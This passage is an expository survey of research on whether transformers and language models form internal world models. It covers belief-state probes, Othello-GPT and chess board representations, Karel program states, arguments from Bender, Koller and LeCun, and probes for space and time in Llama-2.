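Suppose the observer starts with *b* = 0.5 and the machine prints a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine was in state A rises to 0.9. The machine may since have switched states, so the new *b* is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the chance of another 1 is 0.692. If another 1 appears, the same two steps raise *b* to 0.777 and the chance of a third 1 to 0.722.

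| Symbols so far | Belief that the machine is in state A | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.692 |
| 1, 1 | 0.777 | 0.722 |
| 1, 0 | 0.344 | 0.375 |
| 0, 1 | 0.656 | 0.625 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order and give different predictions, so counting the symbols isn't enough. A perfect predictor must track *b*, because each value of *b* gives a different *p*, with *b* = (*p* − 0.1)/0.8. It needs to remember nothing else, because *b* contains everything that the past symbols reveal about future ones.

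With more states, the belief is a list of probabilities η, one for each state, and the update after a token *x* is

η′ = η*T*(*x*) / (η*T*(*x*)**1**)

The matrix *T*(*x*) gives, for every pair of states, the probability that a machine in the first state prints *x* and moves to the second. The denominator is the total probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

The formula separates two kinds of knowledge. The matrices describe how the machine works in general, and η describes what it is probably doing now. In the story about Anna's marble, the matrices correspond to knowing that marbles fall out of upturned cups, and η to knowing that this marble is probably in the kitchen.

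### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these beliefs in trained networks. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, on the output of a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol moves the point according to its own rule, which squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region inside it. Applying the rules repeatedly produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

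A linear probe found this fractal in the network's final layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it stayed clear in new data when the researchers fitted the probe to only 20% of the sequences. The pattern disappeared when they paired sequences with the wrong beliefs.

The fractal is less surprising than it looks. The beliefs in this process, as in the two-state machine, follow directly from the next-symbol probabilities, so a network that predicts well has to output nearly the same information. By Li and colleagues' standard, the representation isn't clearly emergent.

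Another of their processes is a better test. It prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Remembering the first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but predicting the third requires both. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next bit.

The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences between next-symbol predictions much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). The information was spread across layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

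Shai and colleagues explain that training scores the predictions at every position, so information that is useless for the next token can still lower the loss at later positions. They add that this reasoning is less clear-cut for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens when it needs them, than for a network that has to carry everything forward in one running memory.

These experiments show that beliefs can be decoded. Shai and colleagues did not change the beliefs to see whether the predictions would change too, and their processes had at most five states. The exact belief update processes symbols one at a time, whereas a transformer processes them in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention therefore produces a modified version of the ideal update.

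In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) used the same three-state process to study the gap between good and perfect predictors. During the training of 16 small transformers, both the loss above the unavoidable minimum and the error of a probe for the correct beliefs fell roughly as power laws. This is some of the most direct evidence that prediction and the internal model can improve together.

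However, one network trained for 100 million steps, ten times as long as the others, stopped getting closer to the correct beliefs. The probe's error began to rise and then seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't represent the correct beliefs exactly, so the network may have been settling on its own approximation. Farrugia-Roberts also stresses that the link between lower loss and better representations is only a correlation.

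### Looking for belief states in ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. While Google's open model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea nudged its activations at every token in one of eight directions, which slightly changed its choice of words. The direction in use was the hidden state. The eight directions were ordered in a ring, and each lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

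A linear probe on the new network identified the current direction 57.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer with access to Gemma's exact probabilities would reach 76.2%. But most of the probe's success doesn't require knowing how the hidden state moves. Jerpelea trained a control network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. It reached about 52% on the same documents, probably by recognising the direction from recent words.

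The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence that the main network learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the network's activations for each state and looked for a circle among the averages. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order fitted no better than most others.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found 13 groups of internal features whose activity seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape. If such a shape represents a mixture of beliefs, a position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five groups passed this test at least once. Levinson reports that none of three randomly assembled groups passed, but according to a caption in the paper, one did.

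Levinson also tried to change the model's output by moving its activations towards a corner of the shape. Random groups often did about as well as real ones. Only one group did well on both tests, and it seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The other candidates also concern the writing itself, such as its formality or grammar, so even firm results would provide little evidence about whether the model represents objects such as cups and marbles.

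### What agents must know

A different kind of argument starts from what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. They use "model" in its older sense, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

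The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can repeatedly tip a marble out of a cup and must choose between two goals: the marble lands on the rug at most *k* times in 100 tries, or more than *k* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. If it chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, the marble must land on the rug about 70% of the time, because otherwise the robot would often be choosing the less likely goal.

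The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent must also handle goals made up of as many as *n* steps, succeeding at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Each recovered probability then differs from the true probability *P* by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

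For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.007 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. Handling longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model. In an experiment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. It also shows that a smaller set of simpler goals is enough.

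A base language model doesn't obviously meet the conditions, because pretraining rewards it only for predicting tokens, not for reaching goals. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state, to argue that language models are a special case of world models. But the result of each action is then certain, since the token is just added to the text, and a theorem that recovers the results of actions would recover only that fact.

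Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no world model, even if it always makes the best choice. This result applies only imperfectly to next-token prediction, because a language model outputs probabilities instead of a single choice. Those probabilities show how likely each next token is, but not necessarily how likely a marble is to land on a rug.

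The theorem is more relevant to models trained as agents with reinforcement learning, because they pursue goals over many steps. If such an agent succeeds at a wide range of computer tasks, it probably contains a good model of how files and programs respond. This argument depends on the agent's success at reaching goals, so it applies whether the knowledge came from pretraining or later training.

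### Form without meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no amount of text can teach a system what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what the speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. A training corpus contains only the expressions, and nobody can learn a relation from examples that show just one side of it.

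Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, each with one person stranded on it. The octopus is extremely good at spotting patterns and learns to predict what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but then a bear attacks the person on the other island, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

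The argument holds even if the octopus makes no mistakes. A perfect predictor of the two-state machine still couldn't tell whether the 1s recorded rainy days or winning bets. If two worlds would produce exactly the same text, no system trained only on that text can tell which one it is in.

The best reply is that text can reveal much about the structure of the world that produced it. Shai and colleagues' transformers were trained only on symbols, yet they learned to represent beliefs about hidden states. They couldn't learn what those states were states of, but Li and colleagues' definition of a world model doesn't require that, because researchers supply the link to the outside world when they choose which quantities to look for. So Bender and Koller could be right about meaning even if language models contain world models.

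The bear example also depends on how little the octopus has heard. A modern training corpus contains accounts by people who have met bears, instructions for making spears and descriptions of what sticks can and can't do, so a model trained on it can give usable advice. Bender and Koller could respond that the reader connects the advice to the real bear, but this is a disagreement about the word "understand", which neither lower loss nor better probes would settle.

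### Information that text leaves out

Yann LeCun's main objection is that most of what people know about the physical world is never written down. Few people write that pushing a table also moves the cup on it, because everyone already knows this. In talks, he has said that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and in that time has received at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models receive from text. On this view, text leaves out so much that a system that predicted it perfectly would still not know things that any toddler knows.

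The amount of data is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a page of text may summarise years of observation. People who are blind from birth also learn how objects behave, though unlike a model in pretraining, they can touch objects and act on them. Facts too obvious to state can still affect what people write. Few stories explain that water flows downwards, but when a flat leaks in a story, the neighbour who complains is often the one downstairs.

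This reply works best for facts about which events lead to which others, and less well for quantities. LeCun has a strong case here, because stories rarely depend on whether a nudged marble rolls 20 centimetres or 40, so even a perfect predictor of stories could be unsure how far the marble rolls. Dubois replies that critics confuse tokens with the network's internal representation, which can be richer than the words the network reads and writes. That answers the objection that a system trained on tokens can represent only tokens, but even a rich representation can't recover a distance if the text contains no evidence of it.

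### Errors that accumulate

LeCun also argues that generating text token by token is unreliable in principle, because even a tiny risk of error at each token adds up over a long answer. Pretraining may make this worse because the model learns to continue text written by people. When it answers, it has to continue its own text, and one mistake can make that text unlike anything in its training data.

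The argument assumes that models never correct their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' experiments support part of the argument, but in their tests earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate.

Errors can grow in any system that simulates the future step by step, including one that predicts physical states instead of words. A small error in the marble's speed, for example, grows as the simulation continues. The argument therefore gives little reason to prefer other kinds of world model over language models. It also concerns how reliably a model generates text, which is separate from what the model represents as it processes text.

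### Many local rules instead of one model

For pretraining, the most serious objection is that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the process behind the data. The two-state machine shows how little accuracy a network may lose by not learning that process. The table compares four ways of predicting the machine's output.

| What the predictor uses | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
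| Nothing | 0.6931 |
| The last symbol | 0.6175 |
| The last two symbols | 0.6128 |
| The full belief state | 0.6124 |

A lookup table with four entries, one for each pair of symbols, achieves over 99% of the possible improvement. It has no hidden states and no rule for updating beliefs. Its loss is about 0.0004 above the minimum, so learning the real process would reduce the loss very little further.

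Astronomers using Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets tolerably well for over a thousand years, even though it modeled their motion as circles upon circles around a stationary Earth. Researchers have reported that transformers trained on planetary orbits also predicted the paths well without learning one general law of gravity. A language model could likewise have thousands of shortcuts, each good enough for one kind of passage, and fail when a story combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way.

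Next-token training may encourage such shortcuts. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports an experiment in which transformers learned to find routes through networks of 100 points with about 97% accuracy. Some pairs of positions required different next moves but led to the same place a step later. A model trained to predict one step at a time represented these pairs as hardly more alike than random pairs (a gain in similarity of 0.03 on random networks), while a model trained to predict two steps at once represented them as much more alike (a gain of 0.21).

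This isn't clear evidence of a fault in next-token training, because two places with different next moves are different places, which a correct map should keep apart. Predicting further ahead also created errors. In a small example with the routes A to C to E and B to D to E, it strengthened a connection from A to D that didn't exist. Shai and colleagues point out that perfect prediction of one token and perfect prediction of several would require the same belief states. The two kinds of training can therefore produce different results only while prediction is imperfect, as it is in every real model.

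The best reply to the objection is that the number of local rules needed grows with the number of combinations they have to cover. With 100 objects, 100 containers and 20 rooms, there are 200,000 versions of the sentence in which Anna's marble goes into a cup in the kitchen. A network relying on local rules would need a vast number of them, and most versions would appear too rarely in the training text for it to learn each one separately. One general rule about what happens when someone empties a container covers them all. The two-state machine has no such variety, so it makes shortcuts look more practical than they would be in ordinary text.

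Some evidence suggests that transformers tend to learn compact representations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five hidden processes running side by side. At each step they merged the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The networks ended up using about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly.

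The bias toward compact representations can also lead a network away from the correct model. When Shai and colleagues linked the processes, so that tracking them separately lost information, the networks still represented them separately at first. They added the missing dimensions only gradually, as further training penalised the errors.

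## Transformers trained on board games and programs

In a board game, unlike in ordinary text, a short program can compute the exact state of the world after every move. Researchers can therefore train a transformer on lists of moves alone and compare its activations with the actual board, which never appeared in its input. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose because its world is simple, deterministic and fully known. Its models' predicted moves suggested that they were tracking the pieces, but the study did not look for the board in their activations.

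### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) took that step with Othello, which has simpler rules. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if C4 is black, D4 is white and E4 is empty, Black can play E4 and turn D4 black. According to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), an average move flips 2.2 discs, so a disc often no longer has its original colour.

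Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and nothing in its input indicates which squares are neighbours or that a board exists. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

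Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, the retrained network still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time. But Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to about 7% near the end.

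To look for the board state in the transformer's activations, Li and colleagues fitted a probe for each square that predicts whether the square is empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. They tried linear probes and two-layer probes, which can compute more complicated functions. As a control, they fitted the same probes to a transformer with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

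| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The control is needed because even a network with random weights preserves enough information about which moves occurred for a probe to get about three quarters of the squares right. The two-layer probe did barely better than the linear one on the untrained network but far better on the trained ones, so training had changed what the activations contain. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board. The control makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a trained network could keep a clearer record of the moves than a random one.

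### Changing a disc inside the network

The next experiment tested whether the network uses the board encoded in its activations. Suppose it is Black's turn in the example above. The researchers leave the list of moves unchanged and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reads D4 as black instead of white. If the network uses the encoded board to predict moves, it should stop predicting E4, unless E4 also traps discs along another line.

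Li and colleagues repeated the edit in five successive layers because a single edit was not enough. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back, probably because attention was still bringing in information about the original board from earlier positions. For each test, they took the network's most probable moves, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 test positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

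The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games can't have contained those boards, so the network was not recalling the moves that followed them.

Editing the board changed the predicted moves, which shows that the later layers use the board. The probe could not show this, because it would have been just as accurate if those layers had ignored the board and found legal moves in some other way.

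Othello-GPT's representation of the board therefore meets the main conditions of Li and colleagues' later definition of a world model. It is causal, and it is emergent because the model was trained to predict moves, not board states. It also counts as learned, but only for the colours of the discs. Which squares are occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, so finding that information in the activations doesn't show that the model learned it.

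### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy when they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were only about 75% accurate with black and white labels, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a more complicated form.

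The black/white and mine/yours codings contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no linear function can combine two facts in this way. A two-layer probe can, which explains its success. The network's mine/yours coding is also more practical, because it makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players.

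Editing the board also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues only had to add the vector for "mine" or "yours" at a given square to the activations in each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty", with 0.02 errors. This largely answers the worry that a powerful probe, rather than the model, had computed the board state.

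A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would do poorly, even though the network contains exactly the quantity used in Newton's law. Anyone who looks for cups, tables and forces in a language model faces the same problem. If researchers try many variables until one fits, some may fit by chance, which is another reason to follow a probe with an intervention.

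High accuracy can also mislead, because one can guess part of an Othello board just from facts such as who played on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes' accuracy with that of such guesses and concluded that the case for a world model is strongest when the squares are coded as "mine" and "yours".

Besides the board state, Nanda and colleagues could read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and can even distinguish between moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs and moves that only the opponent could make. They did not test whether the network uses these distinctions. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) found features in the middle layers that seem to mark discs the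 opponent can no longer flip, but the results varied with the random seed.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough by then, because an empty square is more likely to be legal as the board fills up. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and these simpler cues.

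### Chess and the skill of the players

The linear method worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games, possibly because a model needs millions of random games to form clear board representations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected instead that there were too few human Othello games. For chess, 16 million human games were available, about 120 times as many. Karvonen trained a 16-layer transformer with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

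The network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying old games. A linear probe identified what stood on each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Karvonen then deleted pieces from the activations, choosing ones that the network was about to move. Before the edit, 40.5% of its moves were legal on the board without the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edits were less precise than in Othello, since deleting one pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

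Human games also depend on the players' skill, which isn't given explicitly in the moves. A linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the network had random weights.

Karvonen turned this into a skill vector and added it to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Random moves resemble beginners' play, so a network trained to predict moves should continue as a beginner would. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%. The network's output therefore depended on the skill of the people who produced the records as well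 as on the position of the pieces.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) is less encouraging. It searched for sequences of legal moves that would make chess models predict an illegal one. Sequences chosen to make the board probe fail were not very effective at this, and training a model together with a board probe hardly made its moves more reliable. Even when a model predicted an illegal move, the probe's output tended to match the real board. The study concludes that the model's representation of the board has only a weak causal influence on the move it predicts.

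Karvonen's edits show that the internal board has some influence on moves in ordinary games. The two findings are compatible if the networks use both the board and shortcuts to choose moves, and adversarial sequences lead to positions where the shortcuts are wrong. In that case, a network with an accurate internal board can still make an illegal move.

### Programs for a robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on computer programs instead of game moves. The programs were written in Karel, a teaching language whose commands make a robot move around a grid, turn, and pick up or put down markers. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 commands that turns each starting grid into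 its final one. The texts omitted the intermediate grids. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

As the network generated a program, probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. At the end of training, combined accuracy on these three features was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the most complex probe. In the second half of training, probe accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs.

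Jin and Rinard also had a new way to check whether the probe itself was running the program. A complex probe might learn to do this if the activations held only a list of the commands so far. It should then learn just as easily when the same commands mean something else. So they changed the meanings, making "turn right" mean "move forward", for example, recalculated where the robot would be, and fitted new probes to the same activations. Accuracy fell to 53.1% for the linear probe and 76.1% for the most complex one.

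The drop suggests that the activations reflect the commands' actual meanings. But the complex probe was still right 76.1% of the time about meanings the network had never encountered, so much of its original 82.3% accuracy could have come from the probe's own computation. Jin and Rinard also did not edit the activations to see whether the network would write a different program. Their results support the claim that program states can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses them.

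The study still challenges Bender and Koller, who had allowed that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. This transformer was given no way to interpret them and was trained only to predict the next token.

### Seven language models play Othello

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) asked whether the Othello findings extend beyond one small network. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same two kinds of games. The table gives the range of error rates on random games for models not previously trained on ordinary text.

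| Training games | Illegal moves, predicting one move | Illegal moves, predicting two in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 2 million | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| About 24 million | below 0.1% | 2.8–5.5% |

All seven models learned to make legal moves, so the ability does not depend on one design. Learning required an enormous number of games, and the models made many more errors when they had to produce two moves in a row. Pretraining on ordinary text often raised the error rate. After training on 2 million games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 14.1% of the time with pretraining and 10.4% without it.

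Yuan and Søgaard's main test doesn't support their claim to have considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. They matched the activations of one model to those of another and found similarities of 69% to 97%. This shows that different models arrive at similar representations, but not that those representations are of the board. The models in this test were also trained on only 20,000 games, and in random games they chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time. Their activations could be similar because they make similar mistakes, or just because they encode the same list of moves.

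### One board or many narrow rules?

Othello-GPT tracks the board with many narrow rules, whereas a person would update it with one general rule for flips. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, describes a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It does not handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes responds when it shouldn't, so later layers have to correct the error.

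Other neurons specialise in legal moves. The game has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and neurons in three of the network's layers detect about three quarters of these patterns almost without error. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has a large collection of such rules rather than a general algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked this more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In one layer, short decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the board) described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the network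 does use these rules, but it often has other ways to reach the same prediction. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit such rules.

Whether a network represents the board is a separate question from how it computes that representation. A sceptic can argue from this evidence that "world model" is too grand a name for a collection of local rules, but a representation built from many such rules can still be usable. The intervention experiments test the finished representation, and they succeed however many rules contributed to it.

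The network's representation of the board is also more orderly than a set of unrelated rules would suggest. A linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that these directions share a common structure. Their probe has one vector for each square and one for each kind of content, and multiplies the two together. It reads the board with 99% accuracy and has little more than half the parameters of the linear probe. When they used this structure to change "mine" to "yours", even at several squares at once, the predicted moves changed to match with almost no errors. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained each network on games with different rules and found that a board probe from one game could steer play in another.

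Narrow rules may also suit the transformer's design. A person updates the finished board from the previous move. A transformer finishes computing that board only in a late layer, and the early layers at the next position can't use it. Updating the board move by move would require about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post therefore finds it plausible that the collection of rules is close to the best this kind of network can do.

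The objection is more serious for new situations. A general rule for flips would work in every position or in none, whereas a model that uses many local rules can fail only in positions whose patterns were too rare in training. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello model trained on championship games did not always treat identical boards alike when they came from different openings.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests a possible cause of these weaknesses. Training directly rewards a network for representing features that affect the next move. If a disc matters only later in the game, the network learns to represent it indirectly, because later predictions depend on it or because the same weights compute it for other positions. A network may therefore separate two boards less clearly if they allow the same next moves.

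### What these worlds lack

Every move in the random Othello games is legal, and the list of moves completely determines the board. Ordinary text contains mistakes, lies and jokes, which a model has to predict along with everything else. Othello therefore doesn't test whether a model handles false statements correctly. For example, a false statement about where Anna left the marble should not change the model's representation of where the marble is, but it should change its prediction of what the speaker will say next.

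Very little in Othello is hidden, either, except that the game record omits passes. When a player has no legal move, the network must infer that the other player moves again. *How High Is 0.6?* found that Othello-GPT's top choice was legal 99.94% of the time overall, but only 98.67% of the time after a pass. Unlike a pass, a chess player's skill can only be estimated from the moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends the same methods to poker, where chance and unseen cards mean a good predictor needs belief states instead of one definite board.

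These worlds differ from those in stories mainly because they have a fixed list of possible states. On a board with 64 squares, a researcher can cover the whole board by fitting one probe to each square. A story has no such list, since any sentence can introduce a new person, cup or room, and the model has to attach properties to it. Positions in these games are also discrete, so they provide no evidence about continuous quantities such as distance, speed or force.

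Othello-GPT also had 25 million parameters and 20 million training games for a single small world. A general language model has to divide its parameters among all the subjects in its training text, many of which appear in only a few hundred passages.

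## Space and time inside models trained on ordinary text

Researchers can compute the true state of a board game, but not of everything a web page describes. Reference works do give exact values for some of it, such as the coordinates of Paris (48.9° north, 2.4° east) and the year Dante died (1321). If a language model represents such facts as positions on a map or a timeline, a probe should be able to read the numbers from its activations.

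### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the founding experiment. They collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates and ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of the name in every layer and fitted a linear probe, with weights

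*Ŵ* = argmin ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖² = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one name, and the same row of *Y* holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The first term is the squared error of the probe's predictions, *AW*. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, ridge regression, makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples, which matters because the largest model produces 8,192 activations for each name.

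The table gives the probe's *R*² on names it was not fitted to, using activations from 60% of the way through each model. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0.

| Names | Number | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
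| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| New York Times headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Larger models did better on every set. The New York set was the hardest, probably because few texts mention a particular school or bridge there. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, a family of smaller open models, which did much worse. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

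More complex probes raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on world places only from 0.91 to 0.93. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's position whether or not it is prompted to. Accuracy fell when ten random tokens came before the name or when the name was in capitals. The probe worked better on a full stop added after a headline than on the headline's last word, which suggests that the model summarizes the sentence at the full stop.

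### A map, or a list of countries?

A probe could produce a good map from a model that doesn't contain one. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its own training examples and put every French town in the middle of France, so the geometry would come from the probe rather than the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location, so lower is better and random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen no other place in the same country. For places in New York, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not much better than chance, when whole boroughs were left out. Leaving out whole centuries barely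 affected the predicted dates for historical figures. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because the model might instead have features for regions that contain several countries.

*World Properties without World Models* reanalysed the same places and found that predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an *R*² of about 0.96, higher than any Llama-2 model achieved. Within countries, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

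The model does contain some geographic detail within countries, however. When the same study removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Fitting a probe to the whole world mainly improves its placement of countries, where most of the error is, so the probe makes poor use of local detail.

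In a harder test, the probe was fitted without any places from one continent. For every model, its predictions for those places were less accurate than guessing their average position each time. This doesn't rule out an internal map, because a linear probe can extend its predictions beyond the region it was fitted to only if the map is flat. An accurate but curved map could fail this test.

### Whether the model uses the map

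Even a perfect map of space or time in the activations might have no effect on what the model writes. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such an effect in individual neurons. The activity of one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They held this activity at a series of fixed values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried.

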